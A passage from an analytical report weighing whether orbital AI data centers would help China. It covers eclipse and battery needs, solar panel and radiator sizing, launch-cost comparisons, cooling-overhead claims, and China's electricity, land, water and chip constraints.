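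The formula agrees well with data from satellites already in orbit. The European Space Agency's PROBA-2, which observes the Sun from an altitude of 725 kilometers, has an eclipse season of about 80 days, with up to 18 minutes of darkness per orbit. The formula predicts 80 days and 18.3 minutes for that altitude. Cooper and Nikas also simulated a full year at 800 kilometers with a more detailed model of gravity and of Earth's shadow. The simulation gave 222 hours of eclipse, compared with 234 from the formula.

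Some engineering studies wrongly round these eclipses down to zero. Turyshev lists a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers with practically no eclipse. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) assume continuous sunlight at 1,000 kilometers. Cooper and Nikas, however, find eclipses of up to 13 minutes on 56 days a year at that altitude.

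A dawn-dusk orbit without eclipses is possible above about 1,400 kilometers. For this reason, *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an orbit at about 1,600 kilometers, with no batteries for eclipses. But radiation is stronger at that height, and launching there takes more fuel.

### Batteries or pauses

A satellite can carry enough batteries to work through an eclipse, or it can stop computing until sunlight returns. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers would use about 37 kilowatt-hours during an 18-minute eclipse, including the 25 percent Turyshev adds for cooling pumps, radios and other systems. His base case assumes that batteries use only 80 percent of their charge and end their lives with 80 percent of their original capacity, so the satellite would need about 58 kilowatt-hours of batteries, similar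 to an electric car. At the 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram he cites for spacecraft batteries, they would weigh 220 to 390 kilograms. His base case leaves out this battery mass, which would add 2 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt.

The panels also have to recharge the batteries. On the darkest days, they have about 82 minutes of sunlight per orbit to run the satellite and replace the energy it used in the dark, so they need to produce about 24 percent more power than the satellite uses. Designers oversize the panels to allow for aging, so new ones can supply some of this extra power. Near the end of the satellite's life, that spare capacity is gone, and the operator might have to slow the computers for a few weeks a year.

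Pausing would be simpler and would lose only about 3 percent of the year's computing time. The satellite would still need a small battery for its radios, heaters and steering. Its chips would also cool and warm again with each pause, about 1,100 times a year, and repeated temperature swings wear out solder joints.

The effect of a pause depends on the design. If satellites are spread evenly around the orbit, at most 18 percent of them are in the dark at once, and the others can answer users' requests. A large docked structure, or a tight formation like Google's, enters the dark all at once. A training job on such a system would have to save its progress and restart on every orbit, unless the system had enough batteries to run at full power in the dark.

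### Panels for one gigawatt

With no other losses, solar cells with 30 percent efficiency would produce 408 watts per square meter, so generating a gigawatt would take 2.45 square kilometers of cells. This is close to the often quoted figure of 2.5 square kilometers, but a working system needs more than twice that area. The table applies Turyshev's base-case assumptions one after another.

| Allowance | Panel area for 1 GW of computers |
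|---|---|
| None: perfect 30 percent cells, always facing the Sun | 2.4 km² |
| Gaps between cells, heat and imperfect pointing | 3.3 km² |
| Power for the rest of the satellite (25 percent extra) | 4.2 km² |
| 8 percent lost in power conversion | 4.5 km² |
| Recharging batteries | 4.8 km² |
| Aging to 85 percent of original output | 5.6 km² |

At that rate, Orbital Chenguang's 16 planned gigawatts would need about 90 square kilometers of panels. Starcloud's five-gigawatt design allows only 3.2 square kilometers per gigawatt.

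The direction the panels face matters most in the eclipse season, when the batteries need recharging. At that season's solstice, a panel fixed parallel to the orbit's plane would face almost 32 degrees away from the Sun and lose about 15 percent of its power. A satellite can avoid this loss by turning itself or its panels.

How quickly solar cells age depends heavily on their type. Spacecraft have traditionally used triple-junction cells, which stack three semiconductors that each absorb a different part of sunlight. According to Forethought, those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite lost only about 1.4 percent of their power in eight years. Starlink uses ordinary silicon cells, which radiation damages much faster. Forethought assumes these lose 8 percent of their power a year, leaving 66 percent after five years, so the array has to start out about 50 percent larger than it would need to be without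 aging.

Generating a steady gigawatt in orbit takes about 8 square kilometers of Starlink-type panels, or about 10 if the satellites' other systems need 25 percent extra. Forethought's ground plants would need roughly 17 to 23 square kilometers of panels for the same output, assuming 20 percent efficiency. So once designers allow for aging, a ground array needs only two to three times the area of an orbital array with cheap cells.

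### Why more energy per panel doesn't mean cheaper electricity

Panels are a small part of the cost of steady solar power on the ground. In Forethought's model, an off-grid plant that delivers one kilowatt around the clock from sunlight alone costs about $20,300. Batteries account for $14,000 of this and the panels and their installation for $5,100, so the plant would still cost about $15,200 if the panels and installation were free.

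Orbit's main economic advantage is therefore that it has almost no night. To get through nights and cloudy spells, the ground plant needs 80 kilowatt-hours of storage for each kilowatt of steady power. The satellite needs less than half a kilowatt-hour, even after allowing for battery wear.

But launching the satellite's panels adds to their cost. The next table compares the cost of one steady kilowatt from each source, using Forethought's prices, including its estimate of about $1,500 per kilogram for current launches. The orbital rows cover only the panels, not the batteries needed during eclipses.

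| Source of one steady kilowatt | Equipment | Launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground solar, batteries and gas backup | $5,600 | none | $5,600 |
| Ground solar and batteries only | $20,300 | none | $20,300 |
| Starlink-type panels in orbit | $1,200 | $26,300 | $27,500 |
| Lighter silicon panels in orbit (design estimate) | $750 | $12,600 | $13,400 |

Launching Starlink-type panels costs about 22 times as much as the equipment itself. They would match the cost of ground solar with gas backup if launch prices fell to about $250 per kilogram, and the cost of ground solar with only batteries at about $1,090. The lighter panels would already be cheaper than ground solar with batteries, but Forethought treats them as the limit of what engineers could achieve with silicon.

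This comparison favors orbit because Forethought charges the full price of the ground plant to the five years that it assumes orbital panels last. Elsewhere in the study, it spreads the cost of ground facilities over 20 years. If the ground plants also ran for 20 years, with one change of batteries, the operator would launch four generations of orbital panels in that time. Without interest, the launch price at which Starlink-type panels break even would then drop from $250 to about $40 per kilogram against the plant with gas backup, and from $1,090 to about $420 against the battery plant. Interest would move these thresholds partway back up, because the ground plant's owner pays more at the start.

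Cheaper batteries would also make data centers on the ground more competitive. If batteries cost $50 per kilowatt-hour instead of $175, Forethought's break-even point against the battery plant falls to $519 per kilogram. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so its developers would probably pay less for ground equipment than the model assumes.

The price of space panels is even less certain than the price of launch. Forethought puts silicon cells at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt and a complete Starlink-type array at $0.75, slightly less than an installed ground system at $0.85 to $1.10, since an array in space needs no weatherproofing or heavy mounts. But Gaalema and colleagues estimate $10 to $30 per watt for a Starlink-type panel today, though they call their cost figures very rough. At those prices, the panels for one steady kilowatt would cost $16,000 to $48,000 before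 launch, and even free launch would not make them competitive with ground solar and gas. Mass production makes the lower estimate more believable for SpaceX, but a Chinese company building its first few satellites may pay much more.

### Concentrator cells

Chinese engineers are testing a way to use less of the expensive material. *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (付, 2026) reports that Orbital Chenguang's first satellite, Chenguang-1, carries a concentrator solar cell for trials in orbit. The cell came from the consortium working on Beijing's space data center.

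A concentrator uses lenses or mirrors to focus sunlight onto a much smaller cell. With tenfold concentration, a square meter of collecting surface needs only about a tenth of a square meter of semiconductor. The array still has to catch as much sunlight, so generating a gigawatt would take several square kilometers of collecting surface. That area shrinks only if the cells are more efficient.

The savings could be large for triple-junction cells, which Forethought prices at $50 to $100 per watt. Tenfold concentration would cut this to roughly $5 to $10 per watt, before the cost of the lenses or mirrors. That is still far more than Forethought's price for silicon. Even at $50 per watt, the cells would need sunlight concentrated about 67 times for their cost alone to match that of a complete silicon array at $0.75 per watt.

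A concentrator could still be worth its price if it made the whole array lighter. Forethought's Starlink-type panels weigh about 17.6 kilograms per steady kilowatt. An array with half that mass would save about $13,000 per kilowatt in launch costs at $1,500 per kilogram, but only about $900 at $100 per kilogram. Concentrators therefore become less competitive with cheap silicon as launch prices fall.

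Focusing the light requires lenses or mirrors, which add mass. The array also has to point at the Sun more accurately than a flat panel, which loses less than 1 percent of its power when it is 5 degrees off. Concentrated light heats the small cell, which lowers its efficiency unless the array can spread the heat. Fu's report gives no concentration ratio, efficiency or cost for the cell on Chenguang-1, so it is too early to say whether the design saves money.

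## Does the vacuum of space make cooling easier?

The vacuum of space makes an orbital data center harder to cool. A one-gigawatt orbital data center would need about 2 to 2.5 square kilometers of radiating surface to cool its computers alone. The April claim is partly right, because the data center would need no chillers and no water to evaporate. But cooling should account for at most about 20 percent of the electricity used by new data centers in China, so eliminating that use would save half of what the claim implies.

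### Why a vacuum keeps things warm

Heat can leave an object by conduction, convection or radiation. Conduction moves heat through direct contact, as when a hot chip warms the metal plate pressed against it. Convection carries heat away in a moving fluid such as air or water. Radiation carries it away as infrared light, which can travel through a vacuum.

Data centers on the ground rely on conduction and convection for cooling. A satellite can use both to move heat around inside, but it can only get rid of that heat by radiation. The vacuum around the satellite insulates it, much as a thermos insulates coffee. A thermos has almost no air between its two walls, which stops conduction and convection, and a shiny coating that reduces radiation.

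The minus 270 °C that Zhang Shancong's institute cites is a poor guide to cooling because near-empty space contains almost nothing that could absorb heat by contact. *Data Centers in Space*, a short April 2026 assessment by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), concludes that space "does not cool computing hardware efficiently" and that cooling at the scale of a large data center is unproven.

Some Chinese researchers agree that cooling is difficult in space. In a talk reported by China National Radio (2026), Zheng Wen, who works on small satellites at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, named heat as the first obstacle to large-scale computing in space, ahead of radiation damage, though he said the cold on a spacecraft's shaded side helps somewhat. Wang Shangguang, drawing on experience with his university's Tiansuan satellites, told Science and Technology Daily (Guan, 2026) that heat was the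 real limit on computing performance in orbit.

Aili, Choi and colleagues make a better argument for the cold of space in *The development of carbon-neutral data centres in space* (2025). They call deep space a giant heat sink and calculate that a radiator works better there than on the ground, where the warm atmosphere radiates heat back at it. That is correct, but data centers on the ground don't depend on such radiators.

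### How much heat a square meter can emit

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

q = ε × σ × T⁴

- q is the heat emitted by each square meter, in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. It runs from 0 to 1, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- σ (sigma) is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
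- T is the surface's temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

At 45 °C (318 kelvins), a perfect radiator would emit 581 watts per square meter, and a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 would emit 523.

A radiator also absorbs heat. Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At an altitude of 750 kilometers, Earth takes up a little under a quarter of the effective view from each face of a panel that is edge-on to both Earth and the Sun, so each face absorbs roughly 50 watts per square meter. Gaalema and colleagues use lower values, 34 watts at 600 kilometers and 24 at 1,000. In direct sunlight, even a white coating that absorbs only 20 percent of the light would take in 272 watts per square meter.

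| Radiator temperature | Perfect emitter | Emissivity 0.9 | Net, edge-on to the Sun | Net, facing the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 419 W/m² | 377 W/m² | 327 W/m² | 55 W/m² |
| 45 °C | 581 W/m² | 523 W/m² | 473 W/m² | 201 W/m² |
| 80 °C | 882 W/m² | 794 W/m² | 744 W/m² | 472 W/m² |

A radiator at room temperature is almost useless in direct sunlight, so the solar panels have to face the Sun while the radiators stay edge-on to it or in the panels' shade.

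The extreme cold of deep space adds very little to cooling, which depends far more on the radiator's own temperature. If space were at minus 170 °C instead of minus 270 °C, it would radiate back only about 6 watts per square meter, around 1 percent of what a 45 °C surface emits.

Turyshev's assumptions are more cautious than those in this table. He also counts sunlight reflected by Earth and heat from other parts of the satellite, and he assumes that only 85 percent of a radiator's view is open space. At 77 °C, his radiator emits 651 watts per square meter before he subtracts the heat it absorbs. His base case needs 2,500 square meters of radiator for each megawatt of computers. Including heat from the satellite's other systems, that is a net 500 watts per square meter.

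### From a 10-kilowatt node to a gigawatt

Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and a coauthor of Aili's paper, gave similar figures at a forum in September 2026. According to Yicai, his team estimates that a radiator at 40 to 50 °C can shed about 400 to 500 watts per square meter, so a 10-kilowatt computing node may need about 25 square meters. The method behind the table gives 440 to 510 watts over the same temperatures, so Wen's numbers are sound. His 25 square meters corresponds to 400 watts per square meter, the cautious end of his range.

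At 400 to 500 watts per square meter, a gigawatt of computers needs 2 to 2.5 square kilometers of radiating surface, or 2.5 to 3.1 with 25 percent added for the satellites' other systems. Both figures are much smaller than the 5.6 square kilometers of solar panels that the same gigawatt needs under Turyshev's assumptions. If both faces of a radiator have a clear view of space, the radiator panels can be half as large.

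SpaceX's AI1 design has a more compact radiator. According to *看懂太空算力，这一篇就够啦* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the 150-kilowatt satellite needs 110 square meters of double-sided, liquid-cooled panels. Each face would have to radiate about 680 watts per square meter, which requires a temperature of around 70 °C. If the 110 square meters is instead the combined area of both faces, the radiator would have to run at about 130 °C, which is too hot for ordinary AI chips. At AI1's ratio of panel area to power, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 0.73 square kilometers of panels.

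### Hotter radiators and slower chips

A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a hotter radiator needs less area to shed the same heat. Raising the temperature from 45 to 80 °C cuts the required area by about 36 percent.

But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, or heat would not flow toward it. Nvidia's Rubin processor, which draws 1,800 watts, is designed for liquid coolant at 45 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that its transistors then run at 85 to 90 °C. With coolant at 60 °C, the transistors would reach about 105 °C, the chip's limit. With anything warmer, the chip would have to slow down to avoid overheating.

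Hot transistors also leak more current. Designers can limit the leakage with a different type of transistor, but that type needs a higher voltage and switches more slowly. Gaalema and colleagues estimated the effect on clock speed and on the energy per token, the word fragment that a language model processes. The next table uses their estimates to show the hardware needed for the same amount of AI work, with 45 °C set to 100. It assumes the radiator is as warm as the coolant.

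| Coolant temperature | Chips | Electricity | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 92 | 96 | 110 |
| 45 °C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 °C | 116 | 129 | 105 |
| 85 °C | 176 | 151 | 91 |

Warming the coolant from 45 to 60 °C doesn't shrink the radiator, because the chips produce 29 percent more heat for the same work. At 85 °C the radiator is 9 percent smaller, but the satellite needs about 50 percent more solar power and about 75 percent more chips. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from a single published operating point, so the exact numbers need testing. The 35 °C row is also based on a better way of drawing heat out of the chips than the other rows.

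Narrowing the temperature gap between chip and radiator is a safer way to shrink the radiator. Gaalema and colleagues speculate that better cooling hardware could cut the gap to 25 degrees, allowing chips at 105 °C to work with a radiator at 80 °C. That radiator would need about 18 percent less area for the same work than the 45 °C design, though the chips would still use 29 percent more electricity. AI1's radiator, at around 70 °C, seems to depend on a similar improvement or on chips that tolerate more heat.

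### From the chip to the panel

The gap arises because the temperature drops at each step of the heat's route. Heat passes from the transistors through the chip's packaging to a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels for coolant. The coolant carries it to the radiator, where it spreads from the pipes across the panel. Turyshev adds up the temperature drops to find how hot the chip will get.

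A pumped loop can carry a lot of heat over a long distance. To remove 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C, a pump has to move about 2.4 kilograms of water a second. Halving the temperature rise would keep the chips cooler but require twice the flow, and the pump's power use can grow faster than the flow.

In a heat pipe, liquid boils at the hot end, the vapor flows to the cold end and condenses, and a wick draws the liquid back, so the pipe needs no pump or other moving parts. Vapor chambers work the same way in a flat panel, but Gaalema and colleagues put their useful range at about one meter. Satellites with a central block of servers and large radiators will therefore probably need pumps, as AI1's liquid-cooled design suggests.

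Long loops add mass because they need pumps, valves, spare coolant and pipes that unfold or rotate. They are also more likely to be hit by small meteoroids and debris. In Turyshev's model, the expected number of punctures grows in proportion to radiator area and time in orbit. For example, if a 250-square-meter radiator had a 95 percent chance of lasting five years without a puncture, a 2,500-square-meter one would have a 60 percent chance. He concludes that large radiators must be divided into sections that can be shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

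### The International Space Station's radiators

The International Space Station shows how much such a system weighs. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) describes two separate ammonia loops, each designed to remove 35 kilowatts of heat. They feed six main radiators, each of which is 23.3 meters long and 3.4 meters wide and weighs 1,123 kilograms.

Together, the six radiators have about 475 square meters of panels and weigh 6.7 tonnes, or 96 kilograms for each kilowatt of heat. The two loops' pump modules, ammonia and nitrogen tanks, and rotating joints add about 3 tonnes, bringing the total to nearly 140 kilograms per kilowatt, not counting most of the pipes and heat exchangers. Turyshev's figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt has to cover an entire computing satellite.

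Scaling up from the station overestimates the radiator area a data center would need, because the station's radiators run very cold. The ammonia has to reach the station's equipment at about 3 °C, and its target temperature on leaving the radiators is minus 40 °C. At full capacity, the radiators shed about 147 watts per square meter of panel. A data center's panel at 45 °C could shed more than six times as much, counting both faces.

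The International Space Station's cooling system is a better guide to the complexity of cooling in orbit. Its radiators turn to stay edge-on to the Sun, then face Earth during eclipses so that the ammonia doesn't freeze. Electric heaters protect the pipes when the station produces little heat. A data center that paused its chips during every eclipse would face a similar risk of freezing. Each radiator also has two separate coolant paths, and valves can close off a damaged one.

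Even so, the system has needed repairs. Tate writes in *International Space Station's Cooling System* that an ammonia pump failed in 2010 and astronauts had to replace it on spacewalks, and that the crew reported an ammonia leak near the same place in May 2013. A computing satellite would have to carry spare pumps or work with less cooling after a failure.

Moving the coolant also takes power. A smaller loop that cools the solar arrays' electronics removes 6 kilowatts of heat on average, and each of its two pump units uses 275 watts. Pumping therefore takes 5 to 9 percent as much power as the heat the loop removes, depending on whether one or both units run. Larger pumps may be more efficient.

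### Lighter radiators

Turyshev estimates that radiators weigh 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter, including their structure and puncture protection. His one-megawatt example would need 5 to 25 tonnes of radiators, and a gigawatt would need 5,000 to 25,000 tonnes.

Wen's team is developing a flexible film with tiny coolant channels, because rigid radiators are too heavy. Its target is 1 to 2 kilograms per square meter. At that density, the radiator for Wen's 10-kilowatt node would weigh 25 to 50 kilograms, compared with 50 to 250 kilograms in Turyshev's range. Yicai does not say whether the target includes the pumps and the structure that unfolds the film. A thin film is also easier to puncture, so it may need shielding or valves that add back some of the saved mass.

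Fu reports that Orbital Chenguang's first satellite carries a flexible graphene radiator for testing in orbit. Graphene is a form of carbon that conducts heat very well along its surface, so it could spread heat across a panel with less metal. But the Stefan–Boltzmann law still limits how much heat each square meter can radiate at a given temperature. Ordinary coatings already have an emissivity of about 0.9, so even a perfect surface at the same temperature would emit only 11 percent more. Any large gain has to come from lower weight or a more even temperature.

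Gaalema and colleagues propose a more radical design, in which each panel has solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. A 4-millimeter vacuum gap keeps most of the solar cells' heat away from the chips, like the gap in a thermos wall. A water-filled vapor chamber 2 millimeters thick spreads the chips' heat across the back without a pump or long pipes.

A panel of 2.9 square meters would power and cool one kilowatt of computing. Each square meter of its back has to radiate about 367 watts of heat from the chips, 80 watts that leak through from the solar cells and 12 watts from Earth. It can do this at 35 °C, which would keep the transistors near 41 °C. The radiator layer weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter, or about 7 kilograms per kilowatt, and it also supports the solar cells, which saves the weight of a separate frame.

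The design also has drawbacks. Its radiator has to be as large as the solar array, while a separate two-sided radiator at 45 °C needs only 41 percent of that area. The solar cells can shed heat only from the front, so they run at 66 °C, which lowers their efficiency from 30 to 27 percent. The chips have to be spread over about 16,000 panels, though a puncture would disable only one panel, and the satellite could route work around it. The design has not been built, but it avoids the pumps and long coolant loops that have failed on the space station.

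### Does cooling use 40 percent of the electricity?

Yan Zhiyong said in April that 40 percent of data centers' electricity goes to cooling. Zhao Hongjie of ADAspace had used the same figure in Guan's March article and argued that the cold vacuum of space could greatly reduce that share.

The figure is too high even for an average data center. In its surveys since 2020, the Uptime Institute, an industry group, has found a worldwide average PUE between 1.5 and 1.6. At 1.56, everything other than the computers, including cooling, power conversion and lighting, uses 36 percent of the electricity.

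New Chinese data centers should do much better. A 2024 action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other ministries set PUE limits for the end of 2025: below 1.5 for the national average, at most 1.25 for new or expanded large data centers, and at most 1.2 for those at the national computing hubs. These are policy limits, and actual PUE varies with the weather and how busy the servers are.

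The table shows the most that free cooling could save for one gigawatt of computers running all year, under the generous assumption that all of the overhead is cooling.

| Ground data center | PUE | Largest possible saving | Electricity saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 40 percent claim | 1.67 | 40% | 5.8 billion kWh |
| Limit for China's national average | 1.5 | 33% | 4.4 billion kWh |
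| Limit for new large centers | 1.25 | 20% | 2.2 billion kWh |
| Limit at national hubs | 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 billion kWh |

An orbital data center also needs power for pumps, radios, steering and other systems. Turyshev assumes this overhead is 25 percent, which is equivalent to a PUE of 1.25, the limit for a new large data center in China. On that assumption, moving to orbit would save no electricity and would only replace grid power with solar power from the satellite's own panels.

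Xie Lina's narrower claim, that orbit needs no energy-intensive air or water cooling, holds up better. A radiator in orbit needs no chillers, the refrigeration machines that many ground data centers use to cool their air or water below the outdoor temperature. It also needs no cooling towers, which evaporate water and leave less for other users where it is scarce. But warm-liquid cooling is removing much of the need for both on the ground. Outdoor air in China is almost always cooler than Rubin's 45 °C coolant, so a data center can cool the liquid with fans and a closed radiator like a car's.

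Cooling costs less on the ground for now. At a PUE of 1.25 and an assumed electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, all the overhead electricity for one kilowatt of computers costs about $150 a year, or $770 over five years. Turyshev's radiators weigh 5 to 25 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching them at Forethought's current price of $1,500 per kilogram would cost $7,500 to $37,500. If Wen's film met its target, launching it would cost $3,750 to $7,500. The launch price would have to fall to about $150 to $300 per kilogram for that cost to match five years of overhead electricity on the ground. These figures exclude the price of the cooling equipment, both on the ground and in orbit.

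## Would orbit free China's AI from limits on land, electricity, water and emissions?

Putting data centers in orbit would do little for China's AI at present, because electricity and land are not its main limits. China is short of advanced chips, and a data center in orbit needs as many of them as one on the ground. The case for orbit is stronger in the United States, where grid connections and local opposition slow construction. Computing in orbit could produce lower emissions than computing on China's average grid, but it would not be "zero-carbon".

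### China's electricity supply

CAICT estimates that China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 18.1 percent from the year before, according to Yang. The whole country used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, up 5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Data centers therefore accounted for just under 2 percent of national use. National use grew by about 500 billion kilowatt-hours that year, two and a half times the data centers' total consumption.

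CAICT's forecast of 500 to 700 billion kilowatt-hours for 2030 implies growth of 21 to 29 percent a year, faster than in 2025. Even so, data centers would add only 60 to 100 billion kilowatt-hours of demand a year on average, or 12 to 20 percent of what the country added in 2025.

Other forecasts vary widely, partly because analysts disagree about how much electricity data centers use today. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues at the consultancy Rystad Energy, forecasts 289 billion kilowatt-hours, up from a 2025 level that works out to about 120 billion. Growth figures in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* imply about 280 billion. *China's Data Center Power Demand Could Quadruple by 2030*, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, forecasts 774 billion, which would still be only 6 percent of national use.

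Supply is growing quickly too. China had 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, about 540 gigawatts (16.1 percent) more than a year earlier, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026). Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) puts the total at 4,160 gigawatts by the end of October 2026. The average plant ran 214 hours less in those ten months than in the same period of 2025. Part of that drop reflects the growing share of wind and solar plants, which run fewer hours than coal plants, but it doesn't suggest a national power shortage.

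*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that the government wants to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. At a capacity factor of 20 percent, the renewable part alone would average about 200 gigawatts, compared with 16 gigawatts for Orbital Chenguang's complete plan, due in the 2030s.

### Data in the east, power in the west

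Local shortages can occur even when national supply is sufficient. Most Chinese data centers are in and around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera in *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that these places have trouble supplying power and restrict new data centers. He added that China runs its grid mainly province by province, which makes it harder to send surplus electricity from one region to another.

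Since 2022, China has responded to these limits by moving computing to where power is available. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy (东数西算), data centers in the west handle work from the east that can tolerate a delay. According to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Damien Ma, 2026), the energy plan released in June 2026 goes further by treating computing as a source of electricity demand and promoting direct connections between data centers and wind or solar plants. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators often have to turn away surplus wind and solar power.

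The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), from an Australian policy institute, gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan (under 3 cents) per kilowatt-hour for some solar projects in western China, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. At the lower price, five years of electricity for computers that draw one kilowatt costs about $1,200. Putting enough Starlink-type panels in orbit to supply the same power would cost about $27,500 at current launch prices.

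The policy has worked less well than its planners hoped, but not for lack of electricity. According to The Strategist, some western data centers use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Many lack fast fiber-optic links, skilled staff and local customers, and they are too far from eastern users for work that needs instant answers. Some were built speculatively because local governments offered subsidies. Beijing has since set a target of at least 60 percent utilization and restricted new large data centers where existing ones are less than half used.

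Filling the western data centers and laying more fiber to them would therefore be a cheaper way to relieve the eastern grids than moving computing to orbit. Orbit would share several of the west's handicaps. It has no local customers or repair staff at all, and its links to users are slower than fiber. Its one clear advantage is that it doesn't depend on power lines between provinces.

### Land and water

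China's shortage of land is also local. An off-grid solar plant large enough for a one-gigawatt data center needs roughly 17 to 23 square kilometers of panels, so matching Orbital Chenguang's 16 gigawatts would take up to about 370 square kilometers. Even if gaps between the rows tripled that area, the plants would cover less than 0.1 percent of Inner Mongolia. However, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to show that builders demolished villages to make way for data centers at Horinger, near the regional capital.

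Water is a better argument for orbit, since much of northern and western China is dry. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. The computers at Huawei's Horinger data center draw an estimated 170 megawatts. If evaporation removed all their heat all year, the site would lose about 2.2 million cubic meters of water, enough to irrigate 5 square kilometers of crops with 450 millimeters of water. The true figure is probably much lower, because the winters are very cold and the site has air-cooled chillers as well as cooling towers.

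Efficiency rules make it harder to save water. Evaporative cooling is an easy way to meet a strict PUE limit, while dry coolers save water but need more power for fans. That extra electricity costs far less than a rocket, and the efficiency rules don't seem to have held the industry back much. Caixin Global's *AI boom puts pressure on China's power grid* (2025) gives a national average PUE of 1.48 for 2023, which already met the limit of 1.5 set for the end of 2025.

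### Why the argument fits America better

In January 2026, eight days before SpaceX applied to launch a million satellites, Elon Musk called electrical power the limiting factor for AI. According to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, he predicted that "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on — except for China".

American utilities had little practice expanding. US electricity demand barely rose for two decades, while China's grew by an average of 8 percent a year, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres*. Tian and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years. In the same article, Wen Yonggang, whose team is developing radiators for orbit, says the United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports many, some from China.

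Local opposition adds to the delay. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

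By comparison, the FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites quickly, in just under ten months. But Forethought doubts that a lack of electricity will stop American AI. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, or from solar panels and batteries, though this costs more.

Chinese builders face fewer of these delays. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running within 20 months, by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The building holds 42 megawatts of computers, about 200 times the power of Orbital Chenguang's entire planned first-phase constellation.

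### Moving a chip to orbit doesn't make another chip

Horinger also shows that China lacks computing capacity. Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the site's power from its rooftop cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. They estimate that it has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, though the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, yet it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

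US export controls explain much of the gap. They restrict China's access to Nvidia's best chips and to the equipment and memory it needs to make its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's longer study of Huawei projects that these constraints will ease little before the end of the decade. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

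Orbital Chenguang's plan would need around 16 million chips, because each of its sixteen gigawatt data centers has room for around a million. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips in total by the end of March 2026. Data centers on the ground couldn't use the chips sent to orbit, and nobody could retrieve them later for a better use.

Moving data centers to orbit would also give up the cheap electricity that helps China cope with its shortage of advanced chips. Lin Boqiang, an energy scholar at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that Beijing is using cheap electricity as a strategic asset in the AI competition, and the paper describes China's energy growth as a way to offset the chip controls. Less advanced chips need more electricity for the same work, but this matters little where power costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Strategist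 reports that local subsidies can halve the electricity bills of data centers that use Chinese chips. In orbit, each extra kilowatt requires more solar panels and radiators, which rockets have to lift, so inefficient chips would be a greater disadvantage there than on Earth.

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger work out to about 940 TOPS per kilowatt with 8-bit numbers. Orbital Chenguang's first-phase target is 5,000 TOPS per kilowatt, more than five times as much. A different number format may explain part of the gap, but the rest would have to come from chips much better than Horinger's.

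The chip shortage could ease if Washington changed its policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But those chips could go into data centers in western China that already have power, cooling and empty racks.

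### Planning for the 2030s

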